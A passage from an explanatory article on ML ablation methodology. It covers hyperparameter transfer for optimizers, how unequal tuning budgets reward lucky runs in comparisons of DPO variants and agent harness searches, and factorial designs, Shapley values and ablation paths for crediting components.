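The 1.1 times figure is less certain than the result for small models. Wen, Hall and colleagues predicted the settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models from smaller ones, and checked the prediction with a full sweep only for AdamW, where the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. If the predictions were worse for Muon or SOAP, the comparison would understate their advantage.

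Qiu, Chen and colleagues argue that something like this explains the shrinking speedups (*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, 2025). They tuned AdamW, Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer called Shampoo on a model with 190 million parameters. For larger models, they adjusted each optimizer's learning rate by a rule derived for that optimizer, and reduced the weight decay in proportion to the model's width. All three alternatives stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters.

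When the researchers instead carried over the small model's settings unchanged, Muon's advantage quickly disappeared. AdamW kept its adjusted settings in this comparison, so the result is a clear case of the first bias. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's advantage at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 times.

Qiu and colleagues checked their rules by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay on the larger models, which never improved the result. This is stronger evidence about Muon's settings than Wen, Hall and colleagues had. But the two studies also used different data and batch sizes, so tuning may not explain the whole disagreement. Small errors matter a great deal because, as Qiu and colleagues estimate, a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in computation. By that estimate, a difference of about 1.2% in loss separates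 a speedup of 1.1 from one of 1.4.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the first study's researchers, introduces Hyperball, a method that fixes the size of each weight matrix and of each update to it instead of using weight decay. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon, and the advantage grew with longer training.

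Hyperball also makes carried-over settings less harmful. When the researchers varied a model's depth from 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate changed by a factor of about 3 for AdamW and 4 for ordinary Muon, but only 1.4 with Hyperball. They explain this with a theory in which, under simplifying assumptions, the speed at which the weights change direction depends mainly on the product of the learning rate and weight decay. Changing one without the other alters this speed, so tuning them one at a time is risky.

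Muon accounts for only part of the larger speedup, because Hyperball helps Adam too. On a public benchmark with a small model, Hyperball cut Adam's training steps from 5,625 to 4,875, but saved none for a version of Muon that contributors had already tuned. Measuring Muon's own contribution would require comparing the two optimizers with Hyperball in both.

### Settings that suit one task

Researchers also carry settings from one task to another. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hurts performance using AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how quickly training algorithms reach a target on nine tasks, from translation to medical imaging. They ran 100 configurations of each of four algorithms on every task.

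Good learning rates for one network or task often failed to transfer to another. For NAdamW, a variant of AdamW, the ranges of best learning rates for two speech recognition networks hardly overlapped, although both networks learned from the same recordings. For AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past updates to AdamW, the best range for medical imaging barely overlapped with the ranges for three other tasks and did not overlap with those for two more. Each range comes from the top 5% of configurations, which is five runs per task, so its exact limits are uncertain.

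The next table shows what each algorithm lost by using one configuration everywhere. The score is the time allowed divided by the time needed, averaged over the nine tasks, so higher is better.

| Algorithm | Best single configuration | Best configuration for each task | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 | 65.5% |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 | 47.0% |
| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 | 61.4% |
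| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 | 41.5% |

NAdamW does best when each optimizer uses a single configuration for all tasks, but Muon does best when the optimizers are tuned separately for each task. Even the single configurations had an advantage because Kasimbeg and colleagues chose them after seeing the results on all nine tasks, so they might do worse on a new task.

The benchmark also shows settings changing the value of a component. One version of Muon divides its extra computation among the processors instead of repeating it on each. Kasimbeg and colleagues scored this version and the ordinary one with settings from two different submissions:

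| | First submission's settings | Second submission's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Muon | 0.297 | 0.383 |
| Muon with divided computation | 0.314 | 0.423 |

Dividing the computation adds 0.017 at the first settings and 0.040 at the second. The change of settings adds more than the new code in either order. (A method called the tunability game divides gains of this kind among the settings themselves.)

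A poor setting can even disable a component. AdEMAMix phases in its slow-moving average during training, and the submission that came second among 13 spread this over 500,000 steps. The tasks lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the average never had much effect and the submission was practically AdamW. Another submission used the average properly and came twelfth, but it reached the language modeling target in 27% of the allowed time, compared with 38% for the second-place submission. A leave-one-out test on the second-place submission would have shown almost no effect from removing the average, even though the average may help on at least one task.

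### Users who don't retune

One objection to retuned comparisons is that many users will never retune. Kasimbeg and colleagues use this argument to justify AlgoPerf's single-configuration track, because searching for settings often takes too much compute in large training runs. Users who can run only one trial would benefit little from a gain that appears only after 100.

The objection is right when a particular system's settings will stay fixed, because comparisons with carried-over settings then measure what the user needs to know. In the learning-rate example, a user who adds the component without changing the learning rate will lose 3 points, and the gain of 5 after retuning is irrelevant. A user who removes the component from the full system and keeps the settings will lose 13 points.

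Comparing components without fully retuning each one is also right when ease of tuning is one of a component's benefits. For example, tuning both CISPO and DAPO's loss perfectly before comparing them hides the fact that CISPO needs less tuning.

But the objection doesn't justify claiming that a component is useless or that it explains a method's success. Those claims would change if someone adjusted the learning rate, which is one of the first settings most teams tune. It also doesn't justify testing a new component at the baseline's defaults when the component comes with its own recommended settings, since a user who follows the instructions will adopt both. The relevant test for that user is to fix the recommended settings in advance and try them on tasks that the component's inventors did not use for tuning.

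## Unequal search and the selection of lucky results

Retuning each variant of a system means searching through settings, which raises the reported score in two ways. It finds settings that suit the system better, and it picks out runs that scored well by chance. Only the gain from better settings remains when the team runs the winning configuration again. A variant's *tuning budget* is the number of configurations a team tries, or the compute it uses, before reporting the variant's score. If the variants in an ablation table have unequal budgets, some components benefit more from both gains than others.

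### A real gain and a lucky one

Suppose a team tries k configurations and runs each one once. Configuration j has an average score of μ_j, and its run scores X_j = μ_j + ε_j, where ε_j is a random error that averages zero. The team reports the highest score, which comes from configuration m. Without a search it would have used configuration 1, so the search appears to gain

X_m − μ_1 = (μ_m − μ_1) + ε_m

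The first term is the real improvement, and the second is luck, which is positive on average because a run with a lucky error is more likely to be selected. A new run of configuration m has a new error, so on average only the first term remains. Luck matters most when the configurations are about equally good. If one is far better than the rest, it is selected whatever its error, so its error averages zero.

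In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected data that can be used to roughly separate the two terms. They used two search programs to tune the prompts of 11 open models for math and law questions. Each search produced a shortlist of candidate prompts, which they scored on questions the search had not used. The highest score on the shortlist was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference score, depending on the subject and the search program.

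Much of that gap is real. The reference is the expected score of a candidate drawn almost at random from the shortlist, and the winner may well be better than a typical candidate. Zhang and colleagues also picked the winner on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, averaging over ten splits. This removes the luck while keeping any benefit from choosing a better candidate, and the resulting scores were 0.1 to 2.3 points above the reference. Luck accounts for the rest of the gap, about 0.7 to 0.9 points in each of the four combinations of subject and program.

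### Credit for components that do nothing

We can calculate how much credit useless components get by luck if we assume that every run's score is a draw from the same normal distribution, whichever components are present. The best of 1, 10, 20 and 30 draws is then on average 0, 1.54, 1.87 and 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, respectively. The table uses these numbers to show the credit for each of three useless components that a team adds in the order A, B, C. The credits are in standard deviations of a single run's score.

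| How the team searches | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 runs of the baseline and 10 more after each addition, reporting the best run so far | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 1 run of each system except the last, which gets 30 | 0 | 0 | 2.04 |
| 1 run of the baseline, then the best of 10 for each later system | 1.54 | 0 | 0 |
| The best of 10 for every system | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, early components look stronger because the table keeps the best run so far, and each new batch of ten is less likely to beat it. The result looks like diminishing returns, even though the components have no effect, alone or together. In the second row, the last component looks strong because the team searched hard for a good version of its finished method but ran the predecessor only once. Selecting lucky runs can therefore inflate any step in a cumulative table, and it most favors the step with the largest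 increase in search.

The second and third rows have much larger errors than the first because the expected maximum rises steeply over the first few runs and slowly afterwards. Going from one run to ten adds 1.54 standard deviations, while going from ten to thirty adds 0.50. A single-run baseline is therefore a more serious problem than a moderate difference between two large budgets.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that also covers non-normal errors, as long as large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. On average, luck then adds at most √(2 ln k) standard deviations to the best score among k candidates, which is 2.15 for ten candidates and 2.61 for thirty. Averaging several runs of each candidate before choosing reduces this gain, and four runs halve it because they halve the standard deviation.

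In the last row, equal budgets cancel the effect of luck only because the systems are equally noisy. Suppose a component leaves the mean score unchanged but doubles the standard deviation from 1 point to 2. The best of ten runs is then, on average, 3.08 points above the mean instead of 1.54, so the component seems to add about 1.5 points.

### Rivals of direct preference optimization

Methods for training language models on preferences are a good test of how much search matters, because researchers have proposed so many of them. The usual point of comparison is *direct preference optimization* (DPO). It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Let r(y) be the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that the model in training gives to answer y divided by the probability that a frozen reference copy gives to it. The loss for a pair is

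−log σ(β × [r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. With a small β, the gap has to grow larger before the loss levels off, so the model can move further from the reference.

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2026, first appeared in 2025), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues compared DPO with seven rival methods. They gave all eight the same supervised starting model and searched β and the learning rate for each. They conclude that the rivals' reported advantages often disappear, and that after tuning the rivals do about as well as DPO or worse.

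Some of the gains from this search were clearly real. Two of the rivals, ORPO and ASFT, originally had no β, which amounts to fixing it at 1. Tuning β on an 8-billion-parameter model raised their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, by 3.5 and 8.3 points. The test's standard error is about 0.8 points, so picking the best of six values would add only about 1 point by luck if the values were all equally good. On a summarization task, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43 points.

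ORPO also gained from a component of DPO's usual pipeline. ORPO originally combined supervised and preference training in a single stage, and in that form it scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, against 23.4% for DPO. When Gorbatovski and colleagues gave it a separate supervised stage first, it scored 24.1%.

One difference between the methods remained after tuning. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO have *pairwise* losses, which depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores. The other four methods have *pointwise* losses, which push each answer's score up or down separately. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the pairwise methods scored 19.0% to 21.5% on ArenaHard, another test with an AI judge, and the pointwise methods scored 13.5% to 17.3%. DPO scored lowest of the pairwise methods, though its margin of error overlaps with those of the other three. The result therefore doesn't rule out that SimPO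 or ORPO has an advantage over DPO.

The search budgets differed. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the listed search ranges give 7 configurations for SimPO, 18 for DPO and 36 for a pointwise method called NCA. If all configurations were equally good, luck alone would put NCA's best score about 0.8 standard deviations above SimPO's. SimPO, a pairwise method, still scored 21.5% on ArenaHard against NCA's 15.1%, so the unequal budgets can't explain the pairwise advantage.

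Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged each method's three best configurations, to check that no method depended on a single lucky one. At 8 billion parameters, every pairwise method still beat every pointwise method on AlpacaEval 2. Averaging only partly reduces the effect of luck, because the best of 24 equally good configurations lies on average 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, and the three best lie 1.56 above it. Fresh runs of the winning configurations would remove this effect entirely.

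### Twenty variants with no search

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, avoided selecting lucky configurations by not searching over them. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants, using one configuration and five seeds for each, and tested it on grade-school math problems. Because making more comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, Li divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, 19, to get 0.26%.

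None of the variants was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 53.9%, a lead of 4.1 points with a p-value of 1.3%. SimPO was significantly worse than DPO, by 11.5 points.

Li's experiment could easily have missed an improvement that most teams would want. With five seeds per method, a standard test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.0 times the standard deviation between runs. At Li's stricter threshold, the difference has to be about 3.4 times the standard deviation. DPO's standard deviation was 2.3 points, so these differences are roughly 4.6 and 7.7 points. Li says that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1 point, but that can't be right, since a gain of 4.1 points failed the test.

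Luck could account for part of ORPO's lead. If all 19 variants were as good as DPO and equally noisy, the best of them would still score an average of 1.9 points above DPO's true score. If Li had reported each method's best seed instead of its average, ORPO's expected lead would also shrink from 4.1 points to about 2.2, because its scores varied much less than DPO's.

A software bug complicates these estimates. The program that shuffled the training data ignored the seed, and 12 of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same training loss in all five runs, so it is unclear what the spread in their test scores measures. After fixing the bug, Li retrained DPO and several other methods with three seeds each. One variant, IPO, beat DPO by 3.2 points, compared with 2.6 in the original runs. Because IPO's lead reappeared in new runs, it is unlikely to be luck, even though it didn't pass the corrected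 test.

SimPO's poor result may come from its settings. SimPO's loss includes a target margin by which the preferred answer should win, and Li set this margin to five times β. Gorbatovski and colleagues used half of β for their 8-billion-parameter model, following SimPO's inventors. On math problems with a 7-billion-parameter model from the family Li used, the best β they found for SimPO was 20, while Li used 0.1. The training data differed, so the best settings for Li's experiment may differ too. Still, a fixed configuration can hurt one method much more than another, as carried-over settings did for the optimizers.

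Li also compared methods at several model sizes. The accuracies below come from the same math test, and those for the 1.5-billion-parameter model are from the runs after the bug fix.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

The order almost reverses. Li attributes this to the size of the model. The larger model was also trained with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, but LoRA made little difference in a check at 3 billion parameters. Answer format explains much of the reversal, since the scores in the table require a strict format. At the larger size, more lenient scoring raises supervised training by 3.9 points to 80.3% and lowers SimPO by 4.9 points to 80.9%. The runs at 7 billion parameters also predate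 the bug fix, so each result is effectively a single run.

Both studies suggest that many published gains over DPO are smaller than they appeared. Neither shows that all the variants are equivalent.

### Keeping whatever scores higher

Search also takes place between the rows of a table when a team follows the keep-if-better rule. Let s be the standard deviation of the measured difference between the systems with and without a component. If the component is useless, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The team keeps it half of the time, and the average gain in those cases is

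s × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8s

If each system's score comes from one run with a standard deviation of σ, then s is about 1.4σ and the average gain is about 1.1σ. Half of that gain comes from a lucky score for the new system and half from an unlucky score for the old one.

If the team uses the lucky score as the new reference without running the system again, the next component has to beat the better of two draws. A third useless component has to beat the best of three, and so on. The table shows a series of useless components tested this way.

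| Order of testing | Chance that the team keeps it | Average gain if kept |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1.13σ |
| Second | 1/3 | 0.85σ |
| Third | 1/4 | 0.73σ |
| Fourth | 1/5 | 0.67σ |

A lucky reference score also hides part of the gain from a useful component. Suppose a component raises the true score by σ. If luck hasn't inflated the reference score, the component's measured gain averages σ and it has a 76% chance of passing. If the team has just kept a useless component because of a lucky run, the measured gain averages only 0.44σ and the chance of passing falls to 63%.

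Rerunning the accepted system before the next test provides a fair baseline for the next component. It corrects the gain credited to the component just accepted only if the team also replaces the old measurements in its table with new ones.

### Accepted edits to an agent's harness

Tian and colleagues ran into this problem while improving an agent's *harness* (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a language model). In an early series of tests on a 9-billion-parameter model, one lucky evaluation set the reference score too high, and the next eight candidate edits all failed even though their scores were within the noise. In a series on another model, the procedure accepted four edits that together lowered the score.

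They therefore changed the procedure. In each round, a language model proposed two edits to the harness. The researchers ran each edited harness four times on 48 travel-planning tasks and kept the better of the edits that passed. They then ran the new harness four more times to get a fresh reference.

These fresh runs show how much luck contributed to the original scores. For three accepted edits to the harness of a 4-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 0.316 to 0.282, from 0.327 to 0.288, and from 0.323 to 0.305. Tian and colleagues picked these rounds as illustrations, so they probably overstate the typical drop. In the final series on the 9-billion-parameter model, the three accepted edits averaged 0.378 in both the original and fresh runs.

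Passing the test was weak evidence that an edit helped. The main rule rejected an edit only if it lowered the average score by more than 0.02. A single run has a standard deviation of 0.023, so an edit with no effect would pass this rule about 89% of the time. Other rules rejected edits that increased certain failures, such as repeated calls to the same tool. One accepted edit could not have affected the score, because it activated a check whose instructions were in a missing file. The fresh score still rose from 0.221 to 0.225 in that round, and a table of discoveries would list the 0.004 increase as the edit's contribution.

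The rule's weakness is clearest on MiniCPM5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. Five of ten proposed edits passed, but the score rose only from 0.106 to 0.110, far less than the 0.035 gain that Tian and colleagues consider distinguishable from noise. The benchmark's official harness scored 0.047, so nearly all of the improvement over it came from the harness they started with, before the search began.

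The edits raised the share of tasks on which MiniCPM5-2B delivered a readable plan from 61% to 71%, but the average score of the delivered plans fell from 0.173 to 0.156, so its overall score barely changed. Two other small models' final scores were also within noise of their starting scores.

The same procedure worked well on the 4-billion-parameter model. Its score on 72 tasks that had played no part in the search rose from 0.164 to 0.297, which luck in selecting edits can't explain. Tian and colleagues then removed groups of components from the final harness:

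| Components removed | Score on the 72 new tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.314 |
| Automatic citation repair and submission reminders | 0.313 |
| Three rewritten policies and prompts | 0.287 |
| Three new tools | 0.224 |
| A file of lessons from earlier runs | 0.194 |

Each of these scores averages two runs, so differences below 0.05 are within the noise. All four groups came from accepted edits, but only the tools and the lessons have a measurable effect, so acceptance was a poor guide to which parts the harness needed.

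### What the same search could buy elsewhere

Even a real gain from search may be smaller than the gain from using the same compute in a simpler way. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 89 command-line tasks with three language models. One method tried five versions of the harness, revising each based on the results. The simpler alternative kept the original harness and gave the agent five attempts at each task.

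When the agents could see whether their work passed the tasks' tests, the original harness solved 67.6% of tasks with one attempt. The search raised this to 69.7%, while five attempts with the original harness, keeping any that passed, solved 82.0%. That comparison overstates the practical advantage of repeated attempts, because users often have no such tests. Without the tests, a single attempt solved 68.2% of tasks and the search solved slightly fewer, 67.4%, while the model solved 72.3% by choosing among its own five attempts.

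The search raised the score of GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three models, from 56.9% to 57.4% on the tasks used for searching. In a separate experiment, the researchers searched on one set of tasks and tested the result on 34 others. On those 34 tasks, GPT-5.4 mini's score fell from 54.4% to 53.0%, and the average over the three models stayed at 63.2%. With two runs of 34 tasks, one extra success adds 1.5 points, so this test rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

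Two other studies of harness search state their budgets. *HarnessFlow* (2026) lets its method and a rival each test 15 candidates, and reports that its method leads by about 7 points on two benchmarks. It also warns that the scores along its search path are for cumulative designs, so they don't isolate the effect of each edit. In *HarnessForge* (2026), the budget counts the agent's runs but leaves out the compute used by the language model that writes the candidates. The same rule applies to the competing harness-search methods, but it could favor one that uses more compute to write each candidate.

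Search produced large improvements when the tasks left more room for them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 play 25 unfamiliar puzzle games with a budget of 2,000 actions. With a fixed harness, the agent averaged 43.3 on a scale that compares its efficiency with humans'. When it could revise the harness as it played, it averaged 77.5, scoring higher on 19 games and lower on four. Both figures use the best result reached during play, so both benefit from luck. But the budgets were equal, and the difference is too consistent across games for luck to explain.

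## Measures that do not depend on one order

A cumulative ablation table describes only one order of adding components, even when careful tuning and fresh runs make its scores more reliable. Several other measures average a component's contribution over many subsets of the other components. These measures require testing more configurations, and an average can hide the one comparison that a particular team needs.

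### Running every combination

A *full factorial* experiment runs all 2ⁿ combinations of n components. A component's *main effect* is its average marginal contribution over every set of the others, with each set weighted equally. In the chatbot example, the data filter contributes 6, 3, 7 or 4 points, depending on which other components are present, so its main effect is 5 points. The main effects of the loss term and the averaging step are 3 and 2 points. The same runs also give the interaction between each pair of components, averaged over the sets of remaining components.

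With five components, a factorial experiment needs 32 configurations, compared with 6 for leave-one-out. The practical difference in compute is smaller, because every run in a factorial experiment contributes to every estimate. If each of the 32 configurations is run once, a main effect compares the average of 16 runs with the average of the other 16, and its standard error is 0.35 times the standard deviation of a single run. If the same 32 runs are spread evenly over the six leave-one-out configurations, each component's credit has a standard error of about 0.61 standard deviations. In the factorial experiment, an average interaction between two components has a standard error of 0.71 standard deviations.

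*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tests all 32 combinations of five components of a language model agent: tools, a planning instruction, a working memory, an instruction to reason step by step, and a prompt to reflect after each step. The main test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 questions that require combining several facts, with answers scored from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct answer. The 16 combinations with tools averaged 0.204 and the 16 without averaged 0.043, so the main effect of tools is 0.161.

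Liu then fitted a model in which the components' effects add up. It explained 92% of the variation among the 32 scores and predicted left-out configurations better than a model with pairwise interactions did. Liu infers that developers can judge each component independently, but this doesn't follow, because tools alone account for most of the variation. A model that estimates the effect of tools accurately will fit well even if its estimates for the other four components are wrong.

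### Running half of the combinations

A *fractional factorial* experiment runs a carefully chosen part of the full set. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, used one to test four components of an agent that writes input files for scientific simulators:

- Retrieval (R) lets the agent search the simulator's documentation by meaning.
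- The final check (S) stops the agent from finishing until its files are valid.
- The optional check (X) is the same test as a tool that the agent can use while it works.
- Memory (M) is a short cheat sheet that the agent always sees.

Four components have 16 possible combinations, and Ho and colleagues ran the eight that contain an even number of components. The table shows the scores for two simulators: GEOS, which models underground processes such as carbon storage, and OpenFOAM, which models fluids. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the agent's files match a reference solution.

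| Components present | GEOS | OpenFOAM |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.910 | 0.681 |
| R, S | 0.857 | 0.870 |
| R, X | 0.893 | 0.685 |
| R, M | 0.885 | 0.689 |
| S, X | 0.917 | 0.866 |
| S, M | 0.919 | 0.835 |
| X, M | 0.921 | 0.697 |
| R, S, X, M | 0.885 | 0.854 |

Each component is present in four of the eight rows. Every other component appears in two of those four rows and in two of the remaining four, so its effect cancels when we compare the two groups. Interactions between pairs of components cancel too. For GEOS, the main effects are −0.037 for retrieval, +0.011 for the optional check, +0.008 for memory and −0.008 for the final check. Each GEOS score averages three runs, and the spread between those runs implies a standard error of about 0.009 for each main effect. Only the harm from retrieval is clearly distinguishable from zero. In older runs with weaker models, retrieval raised the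 score by 0.115 and 0.175, so it may only harm models that already do well.

The experiment can't separate the R–S interaction from the X–M interaction, because in these eight rows R and S match (both present or both absent) exactly when X and M match. The data give only the sum of the two interactions. The same is true of R–X and S–M, and of R–M and S–X. Statisticians call such effects *confounded*. Each main effect is also confounded with the three-way interaction of the other three components.

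For GEOS, the three sums are about −0.02, +0.01 and less than +0.01, with a standard error of about 0.02, so none is detectable. The S–X interaction is the most likely to matter, because both components run the same check and the final check may make the optional one redundant. Its only estimate also includes the interaction between retrieval and memory.

For OpenFOAM, the final check has a main effect of +0.168, and the other three effects are within 0.007 of zero. These are single runs, but every combination with the final check scored at least 0.835, and none without it scored above 0.697. The GEOS results don't support Ho and colleagues' description of the final check as the strongest component on both simulators. Its main effect on GEOS was slightly negative. On a harder set of GEOS tasks, the optional check and memory together raised the score from 0.720 to 0.768 without the final check,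 and adding it brought the score to 0.783.

Averaging works only if the combinations are balanced. Ho and colleagues ran six combinations on a third simulator, LAMMPS, and all but the bare agent included memory. With a DeepSeek model, they credit the final check with a gain of 0.91 points on a ten-point scale, which is the average score of the four combinations with the check minus the average of the two without it. One of those two is the bare agent, which also lacks memory and retrieval. In the only pair of combinations that differs in the final check alone, adding the check lowered the score from 6.89 to 6.67. The reported gain therefore seems to come largely from other components.

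### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value* of a component is its marginal contribution averaged over all orders of adding the components. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the measure to credit language models that work in a team, derives the formula by grouping the orders. A component's contribution depends only on which components came before it, so all the orders in which the same set S comes first can share one term:

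φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of components that excludes i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The components in S can be added before i in |S|! orders, and the remaining components can be added after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Dividing the product of these two counts by n!, the total number of orders, gives the fraction of orders in which exactly the components in S precede i.

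Two components can be added in two orders, and each order has a weight of one half. The table shows the formula's results for the redundant and synergistic pairs introduced earlier.

| | Redundant pair | Synergistic pair |
|---|---|---|
| A's gain if added first, second | 8, 3 | 1, 8 |
| B's gain if added first, second | 7, 2 | 2, 9 |
| Shapley value of A | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Shapley value of B | 4.5 | 5.5 |

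Each component receives its separate gain plus half of the interaction. In the redundant pair, for example, A receives 8 − 2.5 = 5.5.

Lloyd Shapley's result of 1953 is that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the credits add up to the gain of the full system over the baseline.
- *Symmetry*: two components that make the same contribution to every set receive equal credit.
- *Dummy*: a component that never changes the score receives nothing.
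- *Linearity*: if the score is a sum or average of several scores, a component's credit is the same sum or average of its credits on each of them.

Leave-one-out and add-one-in violate efficiency whenever the interactions between components don't cancel out. A cumulative table violates symmetry because it gives two identical components different credit if one makes the other redundant. Because Shapley values are linear, a team can average them over seeds or benchmarks and get the same result as computing them from averaged scores. This doesn't hold if the team takes logarithms of the averaged scores.

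Main effects usually violate efficiency too, though they equal the Shapley values when no interaction involves more than two components. In the chatbot example, both measures give 5, 3 and 2 points. For the interpretability method GIM, the published scores give Shapley values of about 0.21 for gradient normalization, 0.07 for the layernorm freeze and almost zero for the softmax adjustment. The freeze's value lies between its add-one-in and leave-one-out credits.

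Liu calculated exact Shapley values from the 32 configurations on the fact-combining questions and on a set of math problems.

| Component | Fact-combining questions | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |
| Total | 0.164 | 0.240 |

On the first task, the Shapley value for tools is larger than their main effect of 0.161 because the two averages use different weights. With five components, the Shapley value gives a weight of 1/5 to adding a component first and 1/5 to adding it last, whereas the main effect gives each 1/16. Readers can also use efficiency to check a table like this. The values for math sum to 0.240, and the full agent solved 24% of the problems, so the agent with no components must have solved almost none.

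### Sampling orders

Exact Shapley values require all 2ⁿ scores, which is impractical for a long list of components. A team can estimate them by adding the components to the baseline in several random orders and recording the gain at each step. Each order produces one cumulative table, and a component's estimated value is its average gain across the tables. For ten components, twenty orders need at most 182 configurations, since all the orders share the baseline and the full system, compared with 1,024 for the exact calculation.

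The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders sampled. In the chatbot example, the filter's contribution has a standard deviation of 1.4 points across the possible orders, so an estimate from 20 random orders has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Noise in the scores adds to this error.

Reversing an order is more efficient than drawing a second one at random, because each pair of components then appears once in each relative order. If there are no interactions among three or more components, a component's average gain over the two orders is its gain when added alone plus half of its interaction with each of the others, which is exactly its Shapley value. In the order A, B, C, the chatbot's filter adds 6 points, the loss term 1 and the averaging step 3. In the order C, B, A, the filter adds 4, the loss term 5 and the averaging step 1. The averages are 5, 3 and 2, as before.

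Testing n components in one order and its reverse takes only 2n configurations. A team that already has a cumulative table with five components, as in DAPO, would need four more configurations to complete the reverse table. Interactions among three or more components would make the average of the two orders an approximation, which more pairs of orders would improve.

### Taking the best change at each step

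Fawcett and Hoos (2016), in *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation*, used performance measurements to choose the order of changes. Their method explains why one configuration of a program outperforms another, typically a tuned configuration over the default. It starts at the default and tries switching each differing setting to its tuned value, one at a time. It keeps the change that gives the best performance, then repeats this with the remaining settings until it reaches the tuned configuration. The resulting sequence of changes is called an *ablation path*.

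If p settings differ, the path requires testing up to p(p + 1)/2 configurations besides the default. With 25 settings, 1,000 test problems and 30 seconds per run, this takes about 112 days of processor time. Fawcett and Hoos reduced the time by *racing*, which tests the candidates on one problem after another and drops those that are significantly worse. For CPLEX, a commercial optimization program, racing cut the time from 32 days to 4.6.

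In all five experiments, changing at most four settings could produce more than 95% of the gain. The clearest case was SPEAR, a program for solving logic problems. Tuning lowered its average running time, which included a heavy penalty for unsolved problems, from 570 seconds to 1.3. Changing only the rule for choosing which variable to try next produced 99.9% of that reduction. This share is so high partly because the reduction is measured in seconds. On a logarithmic scale, the same change accounts for 95%.

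The path is greedy, as Fawcett and Hoos acknowledge, and whichever redundant component enters first gets the shared credit. For the redundant pair above, the path would add A first because A alone gains 8 points and B alone gains 7. A would then be credited with 8 points and B with 2. A would get the 5 points they share because of a 1-point difference, which noise in the scores could easily reverse.

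Fawcett and Hoos saw a similar effect when they tuned LPG, a planning program, for a set of logistics problems. Changing a setting called "walkplan" alone cut the running time from 30.5 seconds to 14.9. On the ablation path, they changed it after three other settings, and it cut the time from 1.46 seconds to 1.31. The reduction fell from about half to 10%, so even in relative terms most of the setting's benefit overlapped with the earlier changes. The size of the overlap is uncertain, because the default configuration took 30.5 seconds in one experiment and 43.2 in the other.

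Fawcett and Hoos also ran each path backward, from the tuned configuration to the default, at each step making the change that hurt performance least. For another set of planning problems, the first two changes on the forward path achieved 86% of the total gain, but the backward path showed that two other settings could produce 88%. Those two came 25th and 26th on the forward path, where together they were credited with only 5% of the gain.

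The forward path missed these two settings because they are synergistic. One controls how the program searches for improvements, and the other has an effect only for some values of the first. Changing the first alone brought little gain, so under the greedy rule it was left until later. The two settings are also largely redundant with the pair that entered early. Fawcett and Hoos suggest changing such linked settings together, which moved them much earlier in the path in preliminary experiments.

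An average over orders may be a better guide when the aim is to choose which settings to tune. In *Facilitating Database Tuning with Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2021) ranked the 197 settings of a MySQL database with five measures of importance. For each measure, they tuned only the top 5 or top 20 settings and compared the resulting performance. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, had the best average rank, 1.67, while ablation paths came fourth with 3.45. Zhang and colleagues attribute the paths' poor result partly to a shortage of good configurations in the data. The paths in this experiment also relied on a model's predictions instead of new measurements, so paths measured directly might do better.

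### Settings that changed and settings worth changing

*HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) applies the Shapley value to settings instead of components. It defines several "games", each a different choice of the function v(S), where S is now a set of settings.

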